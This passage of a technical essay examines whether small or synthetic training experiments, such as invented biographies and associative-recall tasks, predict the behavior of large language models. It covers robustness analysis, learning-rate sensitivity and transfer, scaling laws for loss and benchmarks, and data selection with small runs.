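where x is the size of the population and K is the number that the environment can support. In both models, a high r makes a population grow faster when it is small, but also makes it crash faster when it is too large, and the result came from this questionable second effect. If outside predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time, the equation gains a term −px. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r, so the conclusion is reversed. Two models had agreed because they shared an artifact, and a change that neither had included was enough to expose it.

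Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains why independence matters so much. If each of m independent arguments for a conclusion fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. With six arguments and a failure probability of 0.3, that is less than one in a thousand. But suppose that all six also rely on one assumption, which is misleading with probability q. The probability that they all fail is then

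q + (1 − q)pᵐ

and if q is 0.3 as well, the result is still about 0.3, no matter how many further checks someone adds. These numbers are invented, but the biography runs have the same structure, with the data as the shared assumption.

Wimsatt calls agreement that comes from hidden dependence "illusory robustness" and gives an example from evolutionary biology. Almost all of twelve mathematical models implied that group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms, is rarely important. When the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, it had a strong effect. He then found five unrealistic assumptions among the models. Each model made at least three of them, and each assumption made group selection look weaker.

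The biography runs all train a model on a single task, and this is the most obvious shared feature that could make a plateau more likely. Attending to names helps these models only with recalling facts about people. In web text, it helps with many other things, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model trained on web text might therefore develop suitable attention patterns before it sees most of the facts, and the plateau could then be short or absent. Changing the learning rate, size or architecture within the biography experiment cannot test this possibility.

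Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, turned the problem of shared assumptions into a general objection. According to Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, they distinguish three situations, in which researchers know that at least one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or don't know either way. The models' agreement guarantees that the conclusion is true only if at least one of the models is true. Otherwise, the agreement may reflect a feature that the models share but the world lacks.

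None of the biography runs has the data or size of web-scale training, so all of them are false as descriptions of it, and their agreement proves nothing about large models. This objection has less force against the narrower claim about small models. Zucchet and colleagues observed the plateau directly in a small transformer, which is itself a neural network, whereas an ecologist's equations only describe animals. The objection applies when someone extends the finding to systems that nobody has trained.

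*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) separates the common core of the models, C, from the parts that vary, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C together with each of these parts implies a result R, and the parts cover all the admissible alternatives, then C alone implies R. If the parts cover only some of the alternatives, confidence that C implies R should grow with their variety. Levins adds that observation is still necessary, both for choosing the core and for testing what follows from it.

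In the biography experiments, C is the generated data and training by next-token prediction, R is the sequence of phases, and the settings in the table are the parts that vary. The checks support the claim that C leads to R, but they cannot establish that anything like C exists in a large training run. The range of sizes also matters, because a model with 8 billion parameters is an admissible alternative that the checks do not cover.

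Weisberg describes what one would have to add. His example is a pair of equations for prey V and predators P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a is the capture rate, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. On average there are rb/m predators for each prey animal. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the share of prey goes up. This result still holds when the equations include a limit on the prey population, but the original model's endless regular oscillations disappear. One property of a model can thus be robust while another is not. Similarly, the order of the phases in the biography experiment could be stable across model sizes even if their duration is not.

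For Weisberg, such an analysis produces a conditional statement that holds if nothing else interferes. For the biographies, the statement might be that if a model has to learn many unrelated facts about rarely mentioned people, it will first learn the possible answers, then plateau, and then learn which answer belongs to which person. To apply this to a real system, a researcher has to show that the condition is met there and that no other cause prevents the result. The appendix does neither. Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small models trained on such biographies stored and used facts much as large language models do. This helps to show that the condition is met, but a shared mechanism would not by itself imply that large models also plateau.

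Houkes and colleagues report general agreement that robustness on its own is not evidence about the world. They describe several more modest uses for it, including ruling out rival explanations. This seems to me the best use of the biography checks, which make it unlikely that the plateau comes from a bad learning rate, weight decay, a lack of capacity or attention alone.

### What a stronger test would report

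A stronger test would define the end of the plateau, for instance as the first step at which the attribute loss is 5% below the no-knowledge baseline. It would also need frequent checkpoints. By default, Zucchet and colleagues saved one every 125 steps up to step 2,000 but only about every 500 steps after that, which makes it hard to measure small differences between long plateaus.

The researchers could then fit a curve to the lengths, such as

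ln T = c + a·ln N + b·ln P

where T is the length of the plateau in steps, N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. The existing runs suggest that a is slightly below 1. The value of b matters most for large models, because going from 400 million to 8 billion parameters multiplies the predicted plateau by 20ᵇ. If all we know is that b lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the plateau could shrink to 0.4 times its length or grow to 2.5 times.

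The fit should therefore come with an interval, which would be very wide with only three runs. Suppose that the formula is right and that plateau lengths typically vary by 10% between seeds. With one run at each of the three existing sizes, the 95% interval for a new run with 8 billion parameters would extend a factor of about 1.7 in each direction if the researchers already knew the variation between seeds, and about 36 if they had to estimate it from the same three runs. Testing more sizes, with several seeds per size, would narrow the interval far more than testing another value of weight decay.

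The test should also vary the factors jointly, but it need not cover all 1,050 combinations. Training sixty randomly chosen combinations at five learning rates each would take 300 runs, and the published checks already total at least 250. Adding a term d·ln N·ln P to the formula would show whether the effect of size depends on the number of people. For this term to be informative, some populations should come close to filling the smallest model. About 750,000 people would bring that model to one bit per parameter, and the generator's lists allow 810 million different names. The test should also vary sentence order, the number of templates and the inequality of frequencies, since changes in the data have had the clearest effects so far.

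Finally, the researchers should predict the plateau's length for a model size they have not trained. They could fit the curve to models of up to 400 million parameters, publish an interval for 1.6 billion, and only then train several models of that size. Their prediction should be more accurate than assuming the plateau will be as long as it was at 400 million. If the result fell outside the interval, the data could not be the cause, because models of every size would have trained on the same data. The failure would show that the rule breaks down with scale even on invented biographies, without the added difficulties of web text.

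## A learning-rate search that changed an architecture comparison

Zucchet and colleagues tried five learning rates for each architecture in their biography experiments. The choice of learning rates can change such a comparison, as work on in-context recall shows. In 2023, researchers used a small recall task to explain why language models built with several alternatives to attention performed worse. In August 2025, a much denser search over learning rates showed that Mamba, a recurrent architecture, could solve the task at sizes where it had seemed to fail.

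### Multi-query associative recall

The task is a stripped-down version of looking something up in a text. A program generates sequences such as

K 5 R 2 B 9 M 4 R ? M ? K ?

in which the letters are keys and the digits are values. At each question mark the model has to output the value that followed the same key earlier, so the answers are 2, 4 and 5. The program draws new pairs for every sequence, which makes stored facts useless. The real experiments use a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens.

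To answer the three questions, a model must look back 6 tokens to the earlier R, 4 to the earlier M and 12 to the earlier K. Attention handles this easily because it compares the current token with the content of every earlier one. Hyena is a gated convolution, a type of model that weights earlier tokens mainly by distance, using the same weights for every input, and then multiplies the result by a transformed copy of the input. This makes it inefficient at looking back 6 tokens in one place and 12 in another. Mamba has a different difficulty, because it must hold all the pairs in a fixed-size memory until the questions come.

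*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this task, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), because results on an older version had been misleading. The older version had one question, always at the end, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Gated convolutions solved it perfectly, which suggested that they could replace attention, but they were still worse than attention at language modeling. Real text often requires several lookups in one passage, at unpredictable places and with a large vocabulary, so MQAR includes these features.

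MQAR was designed after the language models' results were known, so its agreement with those results explains them but is not a successful forecast. It is appealing as a stand-in for language modeling mainly because it takes little compute, since a two-layer model is enough to test a new design.

### Tracing the gap in language models to recall

Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The best gated convolutions trailed attention by up to 2.1 perplexity points.

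To find out where the gap came from, they needed to know which tokens in real text call for recall. They used a simple rule. If a pair of consecutive tokens has already occurred in the passage, as when "Tim Rice" appears for the second time, the last token of the pair counts as a recall token. They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorized those. The rule picked out 6.4% of all tokens. The share of the gap due to recall is then

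(Δℓᵣ · nᵣ) / (Δℓ · n)

where Δℓᵣ is the difference in average loss on the nᵣ recall tokens and Δℓ is the difference on all n tokens. For example, a Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a perplexity of 5.00 on recall tokens, against 2.16 for a transformer with 125 million. That is a difference in loss of 0.84. Multiplied by 6.4%, it contributes about 0.054 to the average loss, which is as large as the whole gap between the two models. On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters even did better on them than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

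This calculation locates the gap but doesn't prove what causes it. Another experiment came closer to doing so. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolutional model with about 360 million parameters, and these layers operated only on tokens that had already appeared in the passage. Perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98. When the added attention operated on random tokens instead, perplexity stayed at about 6.2.

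Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on MQAR with sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention solved every length with a width of only 64, meaning that its vectors held 64 numbers each. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. The researchers concluded that such models need a width that grows with the text they have to search. Their theorem for convolutions shows only that a certain size is sufficient, so the evidence that narrower models fail came from the training runs. Those runs used four learning rates per architecture, between 0.0001 and 0.01.

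### Do scores on small tasks track larger models?

If a small task explains one gap, a set of them might rank new designs before anyone trains them at scale. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested this with six tasks in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. Three are versions of in-context recall, including one with keys and values of several tokens and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. The others test selective copying, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorizing a fixed list of facts. They scored 21 small architectures on these tasks and trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on the Pile. For each compute budget, they estimated the best split between model size and amount of text and used the perplexity at that split for the comparison.

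Successive versions of Hyena with higher average scores had lower perplexity at every compute budget. Mamba and a hybrid of Mamba and attention showed the same pattern, though that comparison has only two designs. The relationship was noisier across architecture families, and Poli and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to hyperparameters. They tried three learning rates, the highest of which was 0.001, and two values of weight decay.

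The scores therefore help somewhat to predict the direction of an effect, mostly for changes within one family. They don't support forecasts about factual recall, because the architectures scored almost the same on the memorization task and those scores showed no association with perplexity. The ranking of the language models also depended on how the text was split. When Poli and colleagues trained models on single bytes instead of longer tokens, transformers fell behind the alternatives at every budget, so one ranking from the small tasks cannot match both the byte and token rankings.

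### Three thousand runs

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that recurrent models had failed on recall because they are hard to train. They did over 3,000 runs, which took about 20,000 GPU hours. They tested two models based on attention and four alternatives, including Hyena and Mamba, with one or two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048. The easiest sequences had 64 tokens and 4 pairs, and the hardest had 512 tokens and 64 pairs. For each configuration, they searched over learning rates, reported the best result and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

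With two layers, attention solved the task over a wide range of learning rates, while Hyena and Mamba scored near zero at most rates and came close to their best only within a narrow band. Okpekpe and Orvieto reran the original code with the four learning rates Arora and colleagues used and found that this grid could miss the band. Mamba did poorly on long sequences with the old grid, but with a finer grid it solved sequences much longer than its width. The 2023 paper does not cover Mamba, although a blog post about it describes some experiments.

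The one-layer results reversed the usual ranking. Attention recalled about 2% of the pairs and did not improve with width, while a well-tuned Mamba reached 99%. An attention model normally solves this task with two layers. The first copies information about each token into the next, and the second finds the token whose predecessor matches the question. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to do the copying. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution, which mixes neighboring tokens, one-layer attention also reached 99%. Mamba still scored 98% without its own convolution.

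During training in these runs, the test loss of one-layer attention changed suddenly, much as it does when deeper models form the two-step mechanism, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who had recorded only the loss might have concluded that the model had learned to recall.

Okpekpe and Orvieto also tested models on copying a whole string, to check whether the sensitivity was specific to MQAR. Mamba again succeeded only in a narrow range of learning rates, and the model's shape mattered as much as its size.

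| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy in copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

A researcher who matched the transformer's parameter count by adding layers to Mamba would have found that Mamba can barely copy. Had they made Mamba wider instead, they would have concluded that it copies well.

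### Which conclusions fell

The finer learning-rate search contradicted the finding that Mamba cannot recall from sequences much longer than its width. It also undermined the general impression that a recurrent model's MQAR score measures what its architecture can do, since the score may depend mostly on whether the learning rate happened to be suitable.

Much of the earlier conclusion still stands for Hyena. Tuning improved its results, but a sizable gap to attention remained at small widths. In the one-layer runs on sequences of 256 tokens, Hyena needed a width of 1,024, while Mamba needed only 64. The new experiments don't test the gap in language-model loss, because Okpekpe and Orvieto trained models only on synthetic tasks. Linear models with 8 billion parameters trained on real text also show weaker recall.

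Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how easily they learn rather than in what they can express. The evidence is good for Mamba on these tasks, and a rough count of memory is consistent with it. Specifying 64 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens takes about 1,400 bits, while a Mamba layer of width 64 at its usual settings has a memory of 2,048 numbers. The claim goes too far if applied to recurrent models in general, because a fixed memory must fill up at some sequence length and the search did not explain why Hyena still lags.

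Sensitivity to the learning rate is also a disadvantage, even if the best result is perfect. A developer who can afford only one large run has more reason to choose a design that works at most learning rates. Among newer recurrent designs, Mamba-2 was only slightly more stable on MQAR, but DeltaNet was about as robust as attention, so recurrent models don't have to be limited to a narrow band of learning rates.

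### Three reasons for a failure

A model that fails a small task may be unable to represent the solution, unable to find it by training, or badly tuned. The failed run looks much the same in each case, but the predictions for a large model differ. If the model can't represent the solution, the design has to change or grow. If training can't find the solution, a different training method might help. If the model was badly tuned, the failure can't be used to predict anything about the architecture.

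Some failures of the first kind can be proved. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers a task in which the model reads a list of about m symbols, then a number q, then a long stretch of zeros, and has to output the q-th symbol. If an attention layer with a limited window comes first, it can pick out the symbol, and a recurrent layer then has to carry only that symbol to the end, which takes a number of bits proportional to log m. In the reverse order, the attention window at the end no longer reaches the list, so the recurrent layer has to store most of it, which takes a number of bits proportional to m whatever the learning rate. Conversely, if a construction solves the task within a given size, a failure at that size has another cause. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives the dimensions that such a recall circuit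 needs in Mamba.

Bad tuning is the easiest explanation to confirm, since one successful run is enough, but ruling it out takes a dense search. Suppose that a model works only within a band of learning rates whose highest rate is twice its lowest. Four rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.01 are a factor of 4.6 apart. If the band is equally likely to lie anywhere in this range, the chance that one of the four falls inside it is ln 2 / ln 4.6, or about 45%. With eight rates spaced evenly over the same range, at least one would always fall inside the band. If a model fails at all eight rates across several seeds, the first two explanations become much more likely, and deciding between them takes a proof or a construction.

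*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares Mamba-2 with a modified recurrent design on a recall task. At a shared learning rate of 0.001, Mamba-2 scored 0.867 and the modified design scored 0.967. Both did best at 0.003, where they scored 0.955 and 1.000, so tuning removed more than half of the difference. At 0.01, both became unstable and the order reversed. The comparison covered only three learning rates, and a finer search might shrink the remaining gap further.

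The most useful result for comparing architectures is therefore the whole curve of accuracy against learning rate, with the same search effort for each architecture. A table of best scores doesn't show whether a model works at every learning rate tested or only at one.

### Do good settings carry over to large models?

A dense learning-rate search at full size takes too much compute, so developers tune small models and try to transfer the result. The best learning rate usually changes with width. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n weighted inputs. If one training step shifts all n weights by η in directions that match those inputs, the sum changes by about nη, so η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep that change the same as the layer widens. Looking up an embedding involves no such sum, so the embedding layer's learning rate can stay the same at every width. Maximal update parameterization,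 or μP, turns this reasoning into rules for initial weights and learning rates, so that one base learning rate should suit every width.

These rules work well across widths. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, tested transformers, Mamba and several mixtures of the two. With standard settings, the transformer's best learning rate dropped tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 1,024. Under μP, the best base rate stayed the same for all seven architectures. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) covers a much wider range, reporting the same best rate for transformers from 0.24 to 8 billion parameters, all with 48 layers and 1.3 billion training tokens.

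Other changes are harder to adjust for. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), a smaller peak learning rate works better for longer runs, even under μP. In an image-classification experiment in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP transferred well across width but not to a much deeper model. Seo and colleagues did not have this problem with language models of 4 to 32 layers, so transfer across depth may depend on the set-up.

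The alternative is to fit a formula to the best learning rates of small runs and extend it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the best rate was proportional to

N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with twelve times as many parameters and five times as much text, this means cutting the learning rate to about a third. They used the formula for models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, and both did better than models with settings transferred by μP. The 4-billion model, for instance, scored 43.5% against 42.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

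Such formulas can also fail outside the range that produced them. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters and found that the best learning rate at the largest scales was higher than a power law predicted. In one test, they extrapolated from smaller models with about a fifth of the compute of the final run. At the predicted rate, the final run would have needed 8% more compute to reach the best loss. They cut the extra compute to 1.3% by using shorter runs of the full-size model and extrapolating the effective learning rate, which measures how far each step changes the direction of the weights.

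Researchers also disagree about why transfer works. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from standard settings. Nearly all of the benefit came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate. Zhou and colleagues gained almost nothing by tuning that layer separately in their larger models, and suggest that newer architectures with normalization inside attention are less sensitive. Setting a separate learning rate for the embedding layer may therefore matter only at some scales and for some designs.

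All these methods assume that the small and large models learn from the same kind of data, and Seo and colleagues explicitly limit their claim to fixed data. Moving from strings of keys and values to web text changes the data, and usually also the width, depth and length of training, so a learning rate that works for Mamba on MQAR can't be used to predict the right one for a large language model. The band of learning rates that work may not even be narrow on text. In the short runs by Seo and colleagues on encyclopedia text, Mamba under μP stayed stable up to the highest rate in their stability test, although stable training does not guarantee good recall. Researchers could check by training small Mamba models on web text at many learning rates and measuring the loss on repeated word pairs, as Arora and colleagues did.

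## Small models trained on real text

Small models trained on the same kind of text as large ones differ from them only in scale, so if their results fail to extrapolate, a difference in scale is enough to make a prediction wrong. Average loss extrapolates well, but scores on single benchmarks extrapolate much less well. Training small models on two data sets usually shows which one is better for large models.

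### A scaling law for loss

The usual scaling law for loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to the limited amount of text. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the results of small runs.

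Suppose that E = 1.8, A = 100, B = 245 and α = β = 0.3, which are invented values. A model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, would have a loss of 1.8 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 2.60. With a hundred times as many parameters and tokens, the loss would be 1.8 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 2.00. The larger run takes 10,000 times as much compute and cuts the part of the loss above E to a quarter. If α equals β and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, this part is proportional to C^(−α/2), where C is the compute. Its graph on logarithmic axes is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

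*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) fitted a scaling law to five runs with 11 to 411 million parameters. The researchers used it to forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Both forecasts were within 0.7% of the true loss, although the small runs took about 300 times less compute than the large ones. The researchers had first searched 435 small models for good configurations.

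That search probably mattered. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, and 16 were still too few for a reliable fit. With 64 they saw a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one. The search is practical because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

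Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits and found that they agreed near the small models but diverged at large sizes. The further one extrapolates, the more the forecast depends on E, and small runs barely constrain E because their loss is still far above it. Assumptions about E can even change which of two designs is predicted to do better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, and the now standard design had the lower loss at the sizes they tested. Their fits predicted that the older design would eventually overtake it if each design had its own E, but not if both shared one.

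### From average loss to single skills

Gadre and colleagues also forecast how often the 6.9-billion model would answer benchmark questions wrongly. They converted the predicted loss into an error rate with a second curve,

Err = ε − k · exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. The table gives the difference between the predicted and the true error rate, as a percentage of the true one, for models trained on three web collections.

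| Benchmark | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA (completing the last word of a passage) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Average of 17 benchmarks | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

The average benchmark score is easier to forecast than individual scores, partly because errors on different benchmarks cancel out. Benchmark scores are also noisier than the loss, which is averaged over a huge number of tokens. OpenBookQA's test set has 500 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% would often score 2 points higher or lower by chance. The most serious difficulty is that skills develop at different times. If a skill has not begun to develop in any of the small models, their scores contain no information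 about when it will. The average loss hardly depends on any one skill, so it changes little if one develops late.

The near-perfect averages cover only 17 of 46 benchmarks, which Gadre and colleagues chose because a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance on them. The fit also included a run with 1.4 billion parameters. Without that run, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

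In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast scores on individual benchmarks in two steps. They first predicted the loss on each benchmark's correct answers, rather than the general loss, and then predicted accuracy from it. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which had taken a hundred times as much compute. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they predicted 51.3% on MMLU, and the true score was 51.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, they predicted 52.7%, but the model scored 63.8%. The first step overestimated the loss on the answers and the second underestimated the accuracy at a given loss, so both errors lowered the predicted score. The large and small models had the same architecture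 and mixture of training data, so scale is the main remaining explanation for the miss.

### The dispute over benchmark scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 benchmarks on Gadre and colleagues' list and plotted accuracy against loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

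- inverse, where better models score worse
- nonmonotonic, where the trend changes direction
- noisy, where scores scatter widely around a trend
- trendless, where scores show no relation to the loss
- breakthrough, where scores stay flat and then rise steeply

The shape of a curve also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy followed a nonmonotonic curve in one group's models and a clean scaling law in another's, although both groups used several of the same training collections. Their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also affected comparisons between training collections. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured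 it on computer code.

The 39% describes one list of benchmarks, many of them too hard for models of this size, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's models only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend appeared in models with a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular benchmarks might therefore look regular with larger models, but that does not help someone who has only small ones.

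Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reply that benchmark scores are predictable if one fits them directly to compute and keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, in their case at 20. Their law is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy and C is the compute. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0. With four choices, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20.

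This formula produces an S-shaped curve. If α were 0.2 and a model scored 30%, models with a hundredth and a tenth of its compute would score 5% and 15%, and models with ten and a hundred times its compute would score 47% and 62%. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute first grows and then shrinks. A plot of accuracy can therefore seem to show a breakthrough even when the same formula holds throughout.

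The study covered 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens and tested on 12 benchmarks. It fitted the direct law to runs below a certain amount of compute and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better than the direct law did, so a good fit to small runs is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

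The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues leave out runs that score less than 5 points above chance and report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. They also limit their claim to a fixed mixture of training data. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on math and code stayed near chance. Their law therefore describes how a skill grows once it is measurable, but can't be used to forecast when a skill will first appear.

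A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the scale gap in synthetic experiments. The default model in the biography experiments has 44 million parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 33,000 times as much compute if both were trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small transformer trained on the accuracy curves of 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The transformer forecasts the rest of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to individual tokens. Across 66 benchmarks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped function of loss, even though the researchers gave that function the true future loss. It correctly predicted which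 of two runs would end with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, against 63.7% for the S-shaped function.

The method also had the lowest error of those compared on runs with up to 12 billion parameters and on a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, although the method was trained on neither. About 90% of the improvement came from learning the typical shapes of accuracy curves, and the rest from the token probabilities. However, the method needs the first fifth of the large run, so it extrapolates over time rather than from small models to large ones. A developer could use it to stop a bad run early but not to decide whether to start one.

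### Choosing data with small runs

Developers often need to predict only which of two data sets will produce the better large model, not by how much. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict this. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text, then compared the collections in pairs by average accuracy on ten benchmarks. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection at 1 billion in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

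At equal compute, none of the eight scaling-law methods tested beat simply ranking the collections at one model size. Extrapolating each collection's curve can in principle predict when one collection will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size misses. But fitting the curves adds errors, which may cancel out that advantage.

The compute needed to rank the collections depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Easy, runs with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the billion-parameter runs ranked them fairly well, while on BoolQ only the billion-parameter runs gave a useful ranking. Even at that size, repeating a run with another random seed could change accuracy by about 2 points.

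Magnusson and colleagues used the same learning rate for every collection at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that developers tune the final model for the data they have chosen, so a fair test should tune the large model separately for each data set. They show that the small model's learning rate can change which data set does better. At one common rate, a 125-million-parameter model did better on a web collection called DCLM than on a version with more duplicates removed, but at a slightly higher rate it did worse on DCLM.

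Their explanation looks at a single training step. If g is the slope of the training loss, v is the slope of the loss on the test text, and H describes how the test loss curves, a step with learning rate η changes the test loss by approximately

−η(v·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the training data point the model toward the test text, and the second is a penalty for taking a large step on a curved loss surface. Suppose the loss changes by −η + 5η² for data set A and −0.9η + 2η² for data set B, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss slightly more. At 0.1, B lowers it by 0.07 and A by only 0.05. When the learning rate is very small, the second term is negligible and the ranking depends only on the first.

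They tested this on 23 data sets, with target models of up to a billion parameters. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they lowered the small models' learning rate below 0.0001, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for all three architectures. This is a simple way to improve data selection, but it does not help predict learning dynamics, because a model trained at such a low rate may never reach the phases researchers want to study.

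Model size reverses an effect most clearly when training text is repeated. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated a fixed pool of 100 million tokens between 4 and 48 times and mixed it with general web text, keeping the pool at 80% of all training tokens. When the pool came from a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters had a lower loss after 16 repetitions than after 8. At 80 million parameters, only 1.6 times the size, 8 repetitions were better by 0.10 nats, and at 520 million by 0.52, even though the run with 16 repetitions had trained on twice as many tokens. All twelve pairs of runs at the largest size gave the same result.

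They describe the loss after r repetitions with a formula in which one term falls and another rises:

L = A_N + B/√r + P·(N/N₅₀)·r

Here N₅₀ is the size of the 50-million model, B and P are constants, and A_N depends only on model size. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero shows that the best r is proportional to N^(−2/3), so a model ten times as large should be trained on about a fifth as many repetitions of the text. The best r does fall as models grow, but more slowly than the formula predicts. For the 520-million model, the formula gave 4 repetitions, but 8 worked better.

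Keeping several candidate repetition counts worked more reliably. For collections of medical papers and court decisions, they measured loss curves at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters and tracked how each count's disadvantage changed with model size. They used these trends to choose three counts for the larger models before training those models. At both 200 and 520 million parameters, the three included the best of the seven counts they tested. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on the medical papers and 2.49 on the court decisions.

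These experiments change the length of training along with the amount of repetition, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition. They still matter for the biography results, where repeating a few people shortened the plateau. If the best amount of repetition depends this much on model size when the data stay the same, the amount that works best for a model with 44 million parameters is a poor guide for one with billions.

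### How a metric can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden improvements in large models come from the way researchers score them. In the simplest case, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it, an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold. The recorded result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at one size.

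Scoring long answers as right or wrong has a similar effect. If a model gives each correct token in a ten-token answer probability p, it produces the whole answer with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

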